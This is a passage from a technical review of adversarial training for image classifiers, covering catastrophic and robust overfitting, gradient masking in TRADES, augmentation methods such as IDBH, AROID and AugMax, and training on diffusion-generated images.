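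Resetting the weights to their average does not help plain FGSM training. The weights drift in a consistent direction and eventually move the average too, so each reset returns them to a point that is losing robustness. The result with resets was 38.34 percent, about the same as the benchmark's figure without them. This also limits the explanation, which assumes random drift, because Pan recorded the collapse in plain FGSM training, where that assumption fails.

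### The comparison with backdoors

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training data so that the model later gives a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. Zhao and colleagues propose that a collapsed model has two pathways, one that responds to the image and one that responds to the FGSM perturbation, which acts as a weak trigger for the true class. This closely resembles label leaking.

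To test whether the perturbations for each class share a trigger, researchers averaged them by class during training and added a term that pushed new perturbations away from that average. With a budget of 16/255, random-start FGSM training ended at 0 percent accuracy against PGD-10 without the term and 34.0 percent with it. This is consistent with a shared trigger for each class, although the term may also have stabilised training in some other way.

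In both accounts, the collapsed model still classifies ordinary images well, but the training attack no longer finds its weaknesses. Both also involve changing the weights. Zhao and colleagues penalise weights far from their layer's average. They found that fine-tuning a collapsed model on unaltered images helps only briefly before the collapse returns. Pan's resets of plain FGSM training failed similarly. When Pan removed the limit on resets, 68 occurred in 100 epochs.

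The two accounts differ on why the model enters the collapsed state. In the backdoor account, the model learns a shortcut that makes the training samples easier, while in Pan's account it drifts across a plateau with no such gain. The jump in FGSM accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured supports the shortcut explanation, but Pan's interpolation test showed no improvement in the training loss at the collapsed end. Pan also found that the damage was spread widely through the network. Restoring the 20 percent of weight tensors that had changed most raised PGD-10 accuracy only from 4.3 to 13.3 percent, compared with 40.9 percent before the collapse. This makes a small, separate pathway less likely, at least in that run.

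### TRADES can also mask its gradients

Multi-step attacks reduce the risk but do not remove it. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings but different random seeds, and some of the networks appeared more robust than they were.

| Run | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
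|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

Anyone choosing between these models by PGD-10 accuracy would pick the worse one. Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, tries changes to the input and observes the model's output without using gradients. An attack with less information should not normally do better than a gradient-based one, so Square Attack's success is evidence of gradient masking.

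Li and colleagues trace the problem to the TRADES penalty, which measures the difference between the model's predictions on unaltered and attacked images. The attack increases this difference, and training reduces it. The model can reduce the measured difference by making the attack's gradients uninformative. In some epochs, the model was even more accurate on attacked training images than on unaltered ones, much as in label leaking.

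They then repeated each setting ten times and counted the runs in which PGD-10 accuracy exceeded Square Attack accuracy by at least 8 points.

| β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Lower learning rates also helped. With β = 3 and a batch size of 128, reducing the rate from 0.05 to 0.01 cut the number of unstable runs from ten to zero. Some unstable runs recovered without intervention. Their clean accuracy dropped slightly as they did, whereas Pan saw it rise during a collapse. Li and colleagues recommend adding Gaussian noise to the inputs when a measure of gradient masking passes a threshold, so that training can recover without restarting.

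### Which checks detect the failure

The training attack cannot reveal the collapse, and a slightly stronger attack may not either. In Pan's FGSM run, accuracy against PGD-3 rose to 86 percent while PGD-10 accuracy was collapsing. *Fast is better than free* caught its collapses by running PGD-5 on a single batch after each epoch, so this quick check can work for plain FGSM. For TRADES, even PGD-10 was too weak, and the problem showed up only under AutoAttack or Square Attack.

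Another option is to check whether the attack has finished its search. The measure that Li and colleagues use, the first-order stationary condition, is

max_δ∈S ⟨ x + δ − x^k, ∇ₓL(x^k) ⟩,

where x^k is the sample after k steps. It estimates, by a straight line, how much further the loss could rise within the budget. A large value means that the attack stopped too soon. *Auto-ART* uses it to screen models before running more expensive attacks. A small value is less informative, since the search may have settled in the wrong place. In the cubic example, the measure is zero at u = −0.20, although a sample that fools the classifier exists at u = +0.5. Small-step searches from random starting points would find that sample about 30 percent of the time, and ten restarts would find it about 97 percent of the time.

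One of Pan's unprotected runs passed two robustness checks. Its validation accuracy against PGD-10, a multi-step attack, was 59.2 percent, and the training attack still pointed in nearly the same direction as PGD. But on test images, its accuracy was 25.6 percent against PGD-50 and 7.6 percent against AutoAttack. Pan suggests that the model had memorised the validation distribution, but the comparison changed both the images and the strength of the attack, so it cannot show which change revealed the failure.

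## Why does robustness decline late in training?

Catastrophic overfitting happens when the training attack stops finding the model's weaknesses, but robustness can also decline while the attack stays strong. In PGD training, robust accuracy on test images usually peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then falls for the rest of the run, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) named this robust overfitting.

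Robustness can decline late in training even when the adversarial samples are freshly generated. Rice and colleagues ran a new ten-step attack on every batch, but the underlying images are the same in every epoch. The model gets better at resisting attacks on those images and worse at resisting the same attack on new ones.

### The size of the decline

The main experiment repeated the CIFAR-10 training run of Mądry and colleagues, with cuts in the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8 percent shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6 percent by the end of training. Other datasets showed the same pattern.

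| Dataset | ε | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet figures come from continuing to train a published model. Its accuracy still varied by several points between the last epochs, so the size of the ImageNet decline is uncertain. When perturbation budgets were measured by ℓ2 distance, the decline on the first three datasets was smaller, at 1.2 to 5.7 points.

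Lowering the learning rate gradually made the decline smoother but did not prevent it, and the best checkpoint was less robust than with a sudden cut. Wider networks were more robust at both their best and final checkpoints, but the final checkpoint was still less robust than the best one.

### Early stopping

The simplest remedy is to keep the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy. The choice of checkpoint also explains much of the apparent progress since PGD training, including most of the lead that TRADES had over earlier PGD results. The 56.6 percent robust accuracy that TRADES reported on CIFAR-10 came from a checkpoint soon after the first learning-rate cut. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, robust accuracy fell to 49.4 percent. Ordinary PGD training, stopped at its best checkpoint, reached 57.7 percent on the same architecture and against the same 20-step attack.

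Choosing the checkpoint by its test accuracy overstates the result, but only slightly. A ResNet-18 checkpoint chosen using 1,000 held-out training images reached 53.1 percent on the test images, compared with 53.3 percent for the checkpoint that did best on the test images.

Rice and colleagues then tried standard remedies for overfitting on the same network. These included cutout, which blanks out a patch of each image, mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and adding extra photographs whose labels came from an ordinary classifier.

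| Addition to PGD-10 training | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on absolute weights (ℓ1) | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| Penalty on squared weights (ℓ2) | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 extra images | 59.8% | 52.9% |

Only the extra images clearly improved on early stopping. The gap in the last row comes mainly from large swings between epochs rather than a steady decline.

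### Too little data, or wrong labels

A shortage of images may explain the decline, since a training set that is large enough for clean accuracy may be too small for robust accuracy. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained a larger network with and without 500,000 extra images and found that the decline disappeared completely with them. This is strong evidence that the amount of data matters, but it doesn't explain what the model learns in the late epochs or why the decline starts when the learning rate drops.

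Some of the labels may also be wrong, because an attack can change what an image shows while its label stays the same. A model that fits its training set closely enough will learn these errors. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) lists label noise among the earlier explanations of robust overfitting. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports preliminary evidence that training attacks can produce images that no longer fit their labels.

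If label noise causes the decline, the decline should grow with the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues found little decline at ε = 2/255 and more as the budget rose to 8/255. The decline then shrank from 5.3 points at 8/255 to 3.2 points at 16/255, where wrong labels should be most common. But the best robust accuracy also fell, from 47.8 to 31.3 percent, so the model lost roughly a tenth of its robustness at both budgets. These results don't settle whether label noise is the cause. Softer labels, which give the other classes some probability, reduce the decline, but the next explanations also predict that.

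### Curvature after the learning rate drops

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, offer an explanation for the timing. The curvature of the loss is the rate at which its slope changes as the weights move. If the curvature in some direction is too high for the learning rate, each update overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and training cannot stay there. For a learning rate η, a curvature λ and momentum κ (the fraction of each update carried over into the next), staying there requires

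ηλ < 2(1 + κ).

With κ = 0.9, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the limit on curvature from 38 to 380. Training can then move into sharply curved regions, which fit the training images better but where small differences in the weights change the loss a lot.

In PGD training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the highest curvature rose about fourfold between epochs 100 and 150, and the variance of the gradient between batches about doubled. Robust test error rose over the same period. In ordinary training, curvature also rose after the first learning-rate cut, but it fell to almost zero after the second. Xu and Zhang also tested adversarial weight perturbation, which discourages sharp regions by perturbing the weights as well as the images. It kept curvature down late in training, though a high training loss suggests that it also made the model underfit.

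Xu and Zhang derive an upper bound on the loss under attack. One part of it, for each direction in weight space, is proportional to

λσ² = ηγ / [ (1 − κ)(2 − ηλ/(1 + κ)) ],

where σ² is the variance of the weights in that direction and γ is the variance of the gradient. Cutting η lowers this term at once, which fits the jump in robust accuracy after the cut. As γ and λ then grow, the term rises again, which fits the decline. The sizes fit less well. With η at a tenth of its old value, γ doubled and λ quadrupled, the term is still at most a fifth of what it was before the cut. The formula therefore accounts for the direction of the decline better than for its extent.

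### Features that classes share

Wei and colleagues looked at which features the model stops using. Cars and trucks both have wheels, so a wheel helps to distinguish a car from a bird but not from a truck. Suppose that car-only features add 2 to the "car" logit, wheels add 1 to both "car" and "truck", and the other eight logits are zero. The loss on a car is then 0.43. If the model replaces wheels with another car-only feature that adds 1 to "car", the loss falls to 0.37. Early in training, both kinds of feature reduce the loss. Later, according to Wei and colleagues, the model can reduce it further only by giving up the shared features, even though these help with new images.

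To measure this, they multiplied each feature's activation on attacked test images by its weight in the correct class's logit, and averaged the results for each class. They then computed the cosine between the averages for every pair of classes and added up the positive values. With ten classes, the maximum total is 90.

| Checkpoint | Similarity score | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 | 36.9% |
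| Best | 25.6 | 47.8% |
| Last | 9.0 | 42.5% |

The score rose and fell with robust accuracy, as predicted. It barely changed between the best and last checkpoints at ε = 2/255, where there was little overfitting, or when the model learned from another model's soft labels. Wei and colleagues also proved, for a simplified three-class problem, that adversarial training drops shared features entirely above a certain perturbation budget, even though keeping them would always make robust classification more likely.

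However, the last checkpoint was more robust than the one from epoch 10 despite a much lower score, so shared features cannot fully explain the decline. The score also fell to 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting, which has a different cause. Because the score is computed from attacked images, it may drop whenever an attack disrupts the features, regardless of why the model is vulnerable.

### Memorised noise

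In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) attribute the decline to a particular set of training images. They trained 60 models of each architecture, using six methods and ten random seeds, and evaluated each model at its most robust epoch. All 60 ResNet-18s misclassified the same 5,217 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They call such images robustly unlearnable. The number ranges from 8,979 for a small MobileNet-V2 to 1,559 for a large Wide ResNet, which suggests that most of these images rely on features that the smaller networks can't represent robustly, rather than being mislabelled.

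Lee and Chung's theory describes a two-layer network that can represent one useful feature but not another. The network first learns the feature it can represent. The loss on images with that feature then becomes small, so they hardly affect the weights. Images with the other feature are unlearnable and still have a high loss, which the network can reduce only by memorising noise specific to each image. An attacker can exploit the memorised noise on new images, including those whose useful feature the network has learned. Lee and Chung proved that, in this setting, robust test error approaches zero without unlearnable images but stays near 50 percent or higher with even a small share of them. The proof assumes that the training attack changes only the part of the image that holds the useful feature, but practical attacks aren't restricted in this way.

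The experimenters tested the prediction by replacing between 0 and 20 percent of the learnable images in a CIFAR-10 training set with unlearnable ones. The late decline in robustness grew with the share of unlearnable images. This is more direct evidence than a correlation observed during one run, because they changed the supposed cause themselves.

A second test used distillation, in which a model learns to match the class probabilities of an already trained teacher. A teacher that is confident about unlearnable images should lead the student to memorise them, while an uncertain teacher should not. Lee and Chung measured uncertainty by entropy, which ranges from 0 to 2.30 for ten classes. Averaged over five distillation methods, students of a teacher with an entropy of 0.06 on these images lost 7.23 points of robust accuracy after their peak, compared with 0.53 points for students of a teacher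 with an entropy of 1.88. The two teachers differed in other ways, but across a larger collection of teachers, the students' robustness also rose with the teacher's entropy on such images and fell as the teacher's own robust accuracy increased.

Larger networks have far fewer unlearnable images, yet Rice and colleagues found a large decline in robustness at every width they tried. This result is harder to fit with the theory, although in the theory a few such images are enough to cause harm, so their number need not determine the size of the decline.

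The explanations are compatible. A lower learning rate could allow the memorisation that Lee and Chung describe, and that memorisation could in turn cause the loss of shared features. The mismatch that Robey and colleagues describe between the attacker's loss and actual errors could also contribute. However, memorising an image's noise helps in training only if the same image recurs.

### Augmentation with weight averaging

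Fixed augmentation changes the form of an image each time it is used in training. Rice and colleagues found that cutout and mixup gave no benefit over early stopping, but Rebuffi and colleagues found a benefit when they combined such augmentations with weight averaging. They reasoned that averaging works best when successive checkpoints are equally robust but make different mistakes. During robust overfitting, each new checkpoint is worse than the last, which gradually makes the averaged model less robust. An augmentation that stops this decline can therefore make the averaged model more robust, even if it doesn't improve the best single checkpoint.

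CutMix, which replaces part of one image with a patch from another, fits this account. Without averaging, its best checkpoint was about as robust as with random crops, but its accuracy did not decline afterwards. With averaging, it beat random crops by 3.06 points on a medium-sized Wide ResNet. Mixup also stopped the decline, but its best single checkpoint was weaker, and it gained only 0.91 points with averaging. Cutout still led to robust overfitting and, like random crops, gained the least from averaging. The best CutMix model reached 60.07 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without outside data, 2.93 points above the previous record.

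### Images from a diffusion model

A generator can supply entirely new images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce an image. They trained the model only on the CIFAR-10 training images and specified the class of each image it generated, so every generated image came with a label.

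The generator stays fixed, but the perturbations change with the classifier. In each batch, a fresh attack on the current weights alters both the original and the generated images. The generator determines which images the classifier sees and the attack determines how they are altered, so the two methods are complementary.

All models in the table are Wide ResNets, tested with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. The first row shows an earlier model by Gowal and colleagues.

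| Network | Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | None | 200 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 400 | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Every epoch covered 50,000 images in total, so adding generated images did not lengthen it. But the runs with more generated images also had more epochs and usually larger batches, so the images alone account for only part of the gains in the table. Better generators also helped. Rebuffi and colleagues had reached 64.20 percent on the larger network with a million images from an older diffusion model, using twice as many epochs as the run that reached 65.54 percent in the table.

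According to Wang and colleagues, the generated images eliminated robust overfitting, even though the generator learned only from images that the classifier already had. This may be because the classifier saw each generated image too few times to gain much from memorising its noise. In the last row of the table, generated images made up four-fifths of each epoch, and the classifier saw each one fewer than two times on average over the whole run. It still saw each original about 400 times, but the originals made up only a fifth of its training.

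### How far more data and computation can go

Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of models to predict how much robustness further scaling would bring. With a perfect image generator, their formula for the loss is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The other letters are constants that they fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. For imperfect generators, they made B and E depend on image quality.

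According to the fit, earlier models were too large for their training data. A network less than a third the size of the 70.69 percent model reached 71.59 percent with the same computation by training on more images. A much longer run with 500 million samples reached 73.71 percent robust and 93.68 percent clean accuracy. Another model reached 71.7 percent robust accuracy on generated images alone.

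The fitted curve levels off near 90 percent. Even approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. These estimates are a long extrapolation and assume current methods and network designs.

To find out why the curve stops short of 100 percent, three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best network. The people averaged about 64 percent accuracy, roughly 25 percentage points lower than on the same images before the attack. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46 percent.

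Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, some of which no longer showed any clear object. In 39 percent of the invalid images, most labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network, such as when a horse had come to look like another animal. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71 to 79.49 percent.

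So part of the remaining error comes from the test, which still counts only the original label as correct when the picture now shows something else. The close match between the predicted plateau and human accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because only three people took part, all from the research team, and the attack targeted the network rather than them. An attack on a different network would also produce a different set of invalid images.

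### Learning from the generator's representations

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, use the diffusion model in a second way. While removing noise from an image, it computes internal representations, lists of numbers that describe the image's content. Huang and colleagues train the classifier's representation of an attacked image to resemble the diffusion model's representation of the same image without the attack. The loss becomes

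L_AT − λ · cos( g(h(x′)), d(x) ),

where L_AT is the usual adversarial loss, h(x′) is the classifier's representation of the attacked image and d(x) is the frozen diffusion model's representation of the original with a little noise added. A small trainable network, g, translates between the two, and λ is a constant, set to 1.2. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Dataset and network | Generated images | Without alignment | With alignment |
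|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | None | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 71.31% | 72.03% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | None | 49.40% | 51.77% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 54.34% | 56.42% |

On CIFAR-10, alignment added 2.4 points without generated images but only 0.5 to 1.3 points with tens of millions of them, which suggests that aligning with the diffusion model and training on its images provide some of the same benefit. On ImageNet, the ConvNeXt-B gained more than two points with or without generated images, while a vision transformer gained 1.3 points without them and 0.65 with them. The benefit of alignment seems to depend on using a network that has learned to generate images. When Huang and colleagues instead aligned the classifier with a network that had learned to classify noisy images, robust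 accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below the level without alignment.

The 72.03 percent on CIFAR-10 is below the 73.71 percent that Bartoldson and colleagues reached in 2024 with a much larger set of generated images. The ImageNet figure of 56.42 percent was measured at a budget of 4/255, half that used on CIFAR-10, on a network that started from pretrained weights. Huang and colleagues tested only medium-sized networks on ImageNet, so larger ones may well do better.

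## Do samples made against the model stay diverse?

Generated images reduce robust overfitting partly because they give the classifier more varied training images. The adversarial attack then perturbs those images to maximize the classifier's loss, and this objective does not reward perturbations for differing from one another.

### Diversity and hardness

Hardness is how much loss a set of samples causes, and diversity is how much the samples differ from one another. In the two-feature example, every attack on the original weights turns (0.5, 0.3) into (0, 0.8), which has a loss of 0.776, so a hundred attacks produce a hundred copies of one sample. A hundred random points within the same budget would have a lower average loss, about 0.51, but they would lie about 0.52 apart on average.

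*Affinity and Diversity* (Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues, 2020) measured both properties for fixed augmentations in ordinary training. For a model trained without the augmentation, affinity is its accuracy on augmented validation images minus its accuracy on the originals. A large negative value means the augmented images are hard. The paper's main measure of diversity is the final training loss of a model trained with the augmentation. This mixes the two properties, since a high loss can come from varied samples or from samples that are all hard in the same way. *DivAug* (2021) calls this measure "loss diversity" and contrasts it with one based on variance.

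Other measures of diversity leave the loss out. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also suggest the entropy of the augmented image x′ given the original x,

H(X′|X) = −E[ Σ p(x′|x) log p(x′|x) ],

which is zero if a rule always produces the same version and log 8 ≈ 2.08 if it picks evenly among eight. *A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (2024) gives the geometric mean of the samples' spread along each dimension. That value falls to zero if the samples fail to vary along even one dimension.

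Across 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet, neither affinity nor loss diversity alone predicted clean accuracy. Accuracy generally rose with diversity among augmentations of similar affinity, and with affinity among equally diverse ones.

### Why maximising loss narrows the set

For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget ε is −yε · sign(w), which depends on the label y but not on the input. With weights (1, −0.2) and ε = 0.5, every positive input moves by (−0.5, +0.5) and every negative input by (+0.5, −0.5). A larger training set would still produce only these two perturbations, which change only when a weight changes sign.

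Random starting points add little variety when the classifier is linear. With the CIFAR-10 settings of Mądry and colleagues, seven steps of size 2 move each pixel value 14 units across an allowed range 16 units wide. Seven-eighths of the values would reach the limit, and the rest would end within 2 units of it.

Deep networks have different gradients at different inputs, so their perturbations vary more. But the objective still favours a single point for each image. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, let the attacker choose a whole distribution of perturbations and noted that

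E_p[ L(x + δ, y) ] ≤ max_δ∈S L(x + δ, y).

An average cannot exceed the maximum, so an attacker who wants only the highest expected loss puts all the probability on the worst perturbation.

They also measured how far apart PGD samples lie when the attack restarts from random points. On an ordinary network, the ℓ2 distance between samples of the same image averaged 1.56 over 100 test images. Two random perturbations that each move every value in a 32 × 32 colour image up or down by the full 8/255 budget would lie about 2.46 apart. PGD samples are therefore similar but not identical, which is consistent with the many separate maxima that Mądry and colleagues found.

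This narrowing doesn't necessarily reduce robustness to the attack used in training. If the loss is linear within the budget, the single worst corner is the right sample to train on. Narrowness matters more when several perturbations raise the loss by nearly the same amount, or when the classifier must also handle changes outside the budget. For example, a PGD attack never rotates an image or blurs it heavily, even with many restarts.

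### Varying the two properties separately

Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, tested hardness and diversity by applying fixed augmentations to CIFAR-10 images before the PGD attack. They defined hardness as the drop in robust accuracy that an augmentation causes in a model adversarially trained without it. They then adjusted the strength of 12 transformations, such as rotation and shearing, to match them at up to seven levels of hardness. To keep diversity constant, they fixed random choices for the whole run, so cutout, for example, always blanked out the same part of an image.

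Harder samples steadily reduced robust overfitting, but their effect on accuracy depended on how hard they were. For some transformations, slightly harder samples raised both clean and robust accuracy. As hardness increased further, robust accuracy kept rising while clean accuracy fell, and eventually both fell.

In a second set of experiments, they held average hardness roughly constant and increased diversity in three ways:

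- Drawing from up to ten types of transformation instead of one reduced overfitting and raised both accuracies, especially at higher hardness.
- Letting the position of a crop or cutout vary had the same benefits at almost every level of hardness.
- Varying the strength around a constant average raised clean accuracy for almost every transformation, but clearly helped robustness for only three.

Diversity was therefore useful over a wider range than hardness. Li and Spratling used this finding to design IDBH ("improved diversity and balanced hardness"), a sequence of random flips, crops, colour or shape changes, and erasures. The table compares robust accuracy under AutoAttack for IDBH and AutoAugment, a set of transformation rules found by automated search for ordinary training.

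| Augmentation | Small network, best | Small network, last | ResNet-18, best | ResNet-18, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 45.11% | 43.84% | 48.21% | 42.46% |
| AutoAugment | 42.62% | 43.28% | 49.15% | 48.71% |
| IDBH | 46.15% | 45.65% | 50.74% | 49.99% |

AutoAugment helped the ResNet-18 but was too hard for the small network, a narrow Wide ResNet. The small network's "best" checkpoint with AutoAugment is worse than its last because it was selected using a weaker attack, PGD-10. With IDBH, even the last ResNet-18 checkpoint was more robust than the best one trained with flips and crops.

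*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (Yue, Mou and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class has 50 times as many images as its smallest. Of 14 transformations used alone, only a contrast change improved robustness, and three made it clearly worse. Yet adding those three to the other 11 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 32.12 to 34.24 percent. This is good evidence that transformations can help in a mixture even when they don't help alone. But Yue and colleagues counted types of transformation and did not measure how much the resulting images differed, so the images' hardness may have changed too.

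More varied training images can also compensate for using fewer attack steps. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) combines simple and complex augmentations and uses two attack steps instead of ten. The complex augmentations add diversity, and the simple ones keep part of the training close to the original images.

### Learning a policy for each image

IDBH applies the same augmentation rules to every image throughout training. *AROID* (Li, Qiu and Spratling, 2024) replaces them with a second network, the policy network, which takes an image and outputs probabilities for different flips, crops, colour or shape changes, and erasures. Each training step samples an augmentation from these probabilities, runs PGD on the augmented image and updates the classifier. Training updates the policy network once after every five classifier updates.

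Two of its three objectives concern hardness. Vulnerability is the rise in the current classifier's loss when PGD attacks the augmented image. Affinity, here a penalty, is the rise in loss that the augmentation alone causes in a frozen classifier trained on unaugmented images. Together they give the score

[ L(x̂′) − L(x̂) ] − λ [ L₀(x̂) − L₀(x) ],

where x is the original image, x̂ the augmented one and x̂′ the attacked one. L is the current classifier's loss, L₀ is the frozen classifier's loss, and λ sets how strongly the method discourages unfamiliar images. Since many image operations have no usable gradient, the method tries eight augmentations for each image and raises the probability of those that score above the average.

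The third objective, diversity, penalises the policy for giving any augmentation too low or too high a probability. With 16 crop options, the average probability is 6.25 percent, and the penalty applies below about 5.6 percent or above 25 percent. Without this objective, the policy used only a few augmentations, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 50.6 to about 22 percent. Removing either of the other objectives lowered it by about one point or less. In this method at least, rewarding hardness alone made the samples much less diverse. However, the diversity objective also forces the policy to keep using any harmful augmentation on the list.

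On a Wide ResNet, AROID reached 55.91 percent robust accuracy, compared with 55.29 percent for IDBH and 52.26 percent for flips and crops. It increased the computation of adversarial training by up to 44 percent, or by about 10 percent with fewer trials and less frequent policy updates. AROID took 9.5 hours to find a policy for a ResNet-18, compared with 413 hours for IDBH, whose search trains a new model for every candidate.

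Much of the gain came without a policy that adapts to the current classifier. On a ResNet-18, choosing evenly from the same augmentations gave 49.2 percent, achieving about two-fifths of AROID's gain over flips and crops. On the Wide ResNet, reusing the policies saved from an earlier run gave 55.61 percent, 0.3 points below the online version. With 50 million generated images, AROID added 0.17 points, because the extra images had already removed most of the overfitting.

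### The worst mixture of random augmentations

AugMix, a fixed augmentation method, applies three random chains of one to three operations to an image, mixes the results with random weights, and blends the mixture with the original. *AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) keeps the operations random, which provides diversity, but makes the samples harder by searching for the weights that most increase the current classifier's loss.

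To motivate this, they plotted the internal representations of augmented CIFAR-10 images in an ordinary network. AugMix samples spread widely but rarely came near the decision boundary, while PGD samples clustered in a small region around it. The plot covers three classes and one network that had never trained on such samples, so it is better treated as an illustration of the problem than as a measurement.

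A comparison of ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 tests the idea more directly. The last column is accuracy on images with the 15 natural corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich, such as fog and blur.

| Method | Operation settings | Mixing weights | Clean accuracy | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and shifts | – | – | 77.99% | 48.46% |
| PGD training | – | – | 60.94% | 47.71% |
| AugMix | random | random | 78.23% | 62.67% |
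| AugMax | random | worst case | 78.52% | 64.02% |
| AdvMix | worst case | random | 72.36% | 56.89% |
| AdvMax | worst case | worst case | 56.61% | 38.65% |

Searching over everything gave the worst result, and searching only over the mixing weights gave the best. Lack of diversity may not be the only reason. AdvMax also lost more than 20 points of clean accuracy, which suggests that its samples were too hard, as in the last phase that Li and Spratling describe.

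AugMax's advantage over AugMix ranged from 0.4 points on ImageNet to 3.0 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images with the largest network tested. Part of this advantage comes from a new normalisation layer that helps the network handle varied inputs. When both methods used this layer on a medium-sized network, AugMax led by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, an AugMax epoch took about 1.5 times as long as an AugMix epoch, while a PGD training epoch took about ten times as long. The gains were on natural corruptions, so they do not show that AugMax resists PGD.

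### Distributions of perturbations

Another approach keeps the perturbation budget but trains on many perturbations around each image. Dong, Deng and colleagues add the distribution's entropy H(p) to the attacker's objective, which becomes

E_p[ L(x + δ, y) ] + λH(p).

Suppose an attacker can choose between two perturbations with losses of 0.8 and 0.7. Without the entropy term, the attacker always picks the first. With an entropy weight of λ = 0.1, the best split is about 73 to 27 percent, because each probability is proportional to e^(L/λ), where L is the loss.

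In the simplest version, the attack draws Gaussian noise for each pixel value, uses a tanh function to keep it within the perturbation budget, and learns the mean and spread that maximise this objective. The samples were 1.95 apart on average, compared with 1.56 for PGD, and were about as effective as PGD's at attacking the model. Estimating each gradient from k samples makes the method about k times slower than PGD training. A faster version trains a network to produce the distribution for any image.

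*Survival of the Fittest Perturbations* (Dong, Yu and colleagues, 2024) instead varies the classifier's internal features around a PGD sample. For each training image, the method draws eight candidates, measures how far each changes the current prediction, moves the search distribution towards the best four and trains on the best two. It keeps the distribution's settings for the next epoch but always draws new candidates, which avoids reusing stale perturbations. A ResNet-18 reached 52.02 percent under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.68 percent for PGD training and 50.34 percent for the best competing method. The wider search accounts for only part of that lead, because the complete method also aligns gradients and corrects misleading predictions on clean images. Some candidates may not correspond to any image within the perturbation budget, because the search takes place among features.

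### Generators steered by the classifier

Diffusion models can vary an image far more than any of these methods. They can add noise to a real photograph and then remove it while following a text prompt, and more noise allows larger changes. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) systematically compares such methods. Most generate their images once, without using the classifier being trained. A smaller group repeatedly finds the real images that the current classifier misclassifies or that are difficult for it, generates variants of only those, and trains on them. This is a form of online augmentation, though it updates the samples much less often than PGD does.

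Repeated generation takes a lot of compute. In the comparison's standard settings, making five variants of one photograph takes about 110 denoising steps, each a pass through a large diffusion network, while PGD-10 needs ten passes through the classifier. Li, Shi and colleagues left the feedback methods out of their comparison because the experimental designs differ too much from the others, so it cannot show whether those methods' accuracy gains justify the compute.

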